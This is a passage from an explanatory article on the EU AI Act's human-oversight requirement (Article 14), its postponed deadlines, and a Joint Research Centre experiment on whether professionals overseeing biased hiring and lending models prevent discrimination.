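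- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

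Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require a test with seeded errors. Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance to fall between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether the overseers have learned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. An operator could satisfy both items and still approve a crash into an occupied park, because knowing about a bias doesn't guarantee she will notice it in her own decisions.

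An experiment measures whether the person checking the AI's advice catches an error, but it takes money and people who know how to run one. Its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems reasonable when the stakes are low. Where a missed error can kill someone, even a clear checklist result is weak evidence, and the organisation should run the experiment anyway.

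The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for such a requirement and cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it.

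| Kind of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and lending | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay, according to the regulation, is the late arrival of technical standards. Organisations therefore have more than a year to test their checks before the first of these deadlines.

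### An experiment on overseers and discrimination

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the harms that Article 14 is meant to reduce. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

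The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers used these results to train real AI models called random forests, which predate current chatbots. The "generic" models used the applicants' gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

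In summer 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. The AI graded both applicants and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The professionals were in the loop, and the paper describes no deadline. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at the sums or how much money the applicant had returned.

Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission website, calls human oversight alone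 "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

The researchers had warned the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. This gave them something like the awareness that Article 14 requires, but the AI still influenced them. The warning may have reduced that influence. The experiment could not show whether it did, because no group used the generic AI without being warned.

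People generally paid little attention to either AI. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But the AI may have had an unfair advantage, because it had apparently been trained on the results of the same applicants they were choosing from. Gaudeul and colleagues call the low reliance algorithm aversion, but no group received the same advice from a human, so the professionals might have ignored a person's advice just as often.

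The paper also concludes that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Its analysis makes this less clear, since personal preferences affected choices about equally with and without AI. The professionals may have been choosing as they always did, influenced slightly by the grades.

The experiment is hard to use as a test of a human check because nobody asked the professionals to prevent discrimination. They earned money for picking productive or trustworthy applicants, and in later interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Professionals who had that guidance and were also paid for making fair choices might have resisted the generic AI better.

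The published results also don't compare the professionals' choices with what the generic AI would have chosen alone. The AI strongly favoured men and the professionals mostly ignored it, so they probably discriminated less against women than it would have. If so, the human check reduced the discrimination without eliminating it, but also made choosing the best performers somewhat less likely.

Discrimination is difficult to plant in a test as a deliberate error, because a single choice of a man over a woman doesn't show discrimination. Testers would need many pairs of applicants who differ only in gender, with the man and the woman appearing first on the screen equally often. Before the test, they could decide how far from 50% the share of women chosen may be. They could then compare that share for the AI alone, the overseers alone, and the two together.
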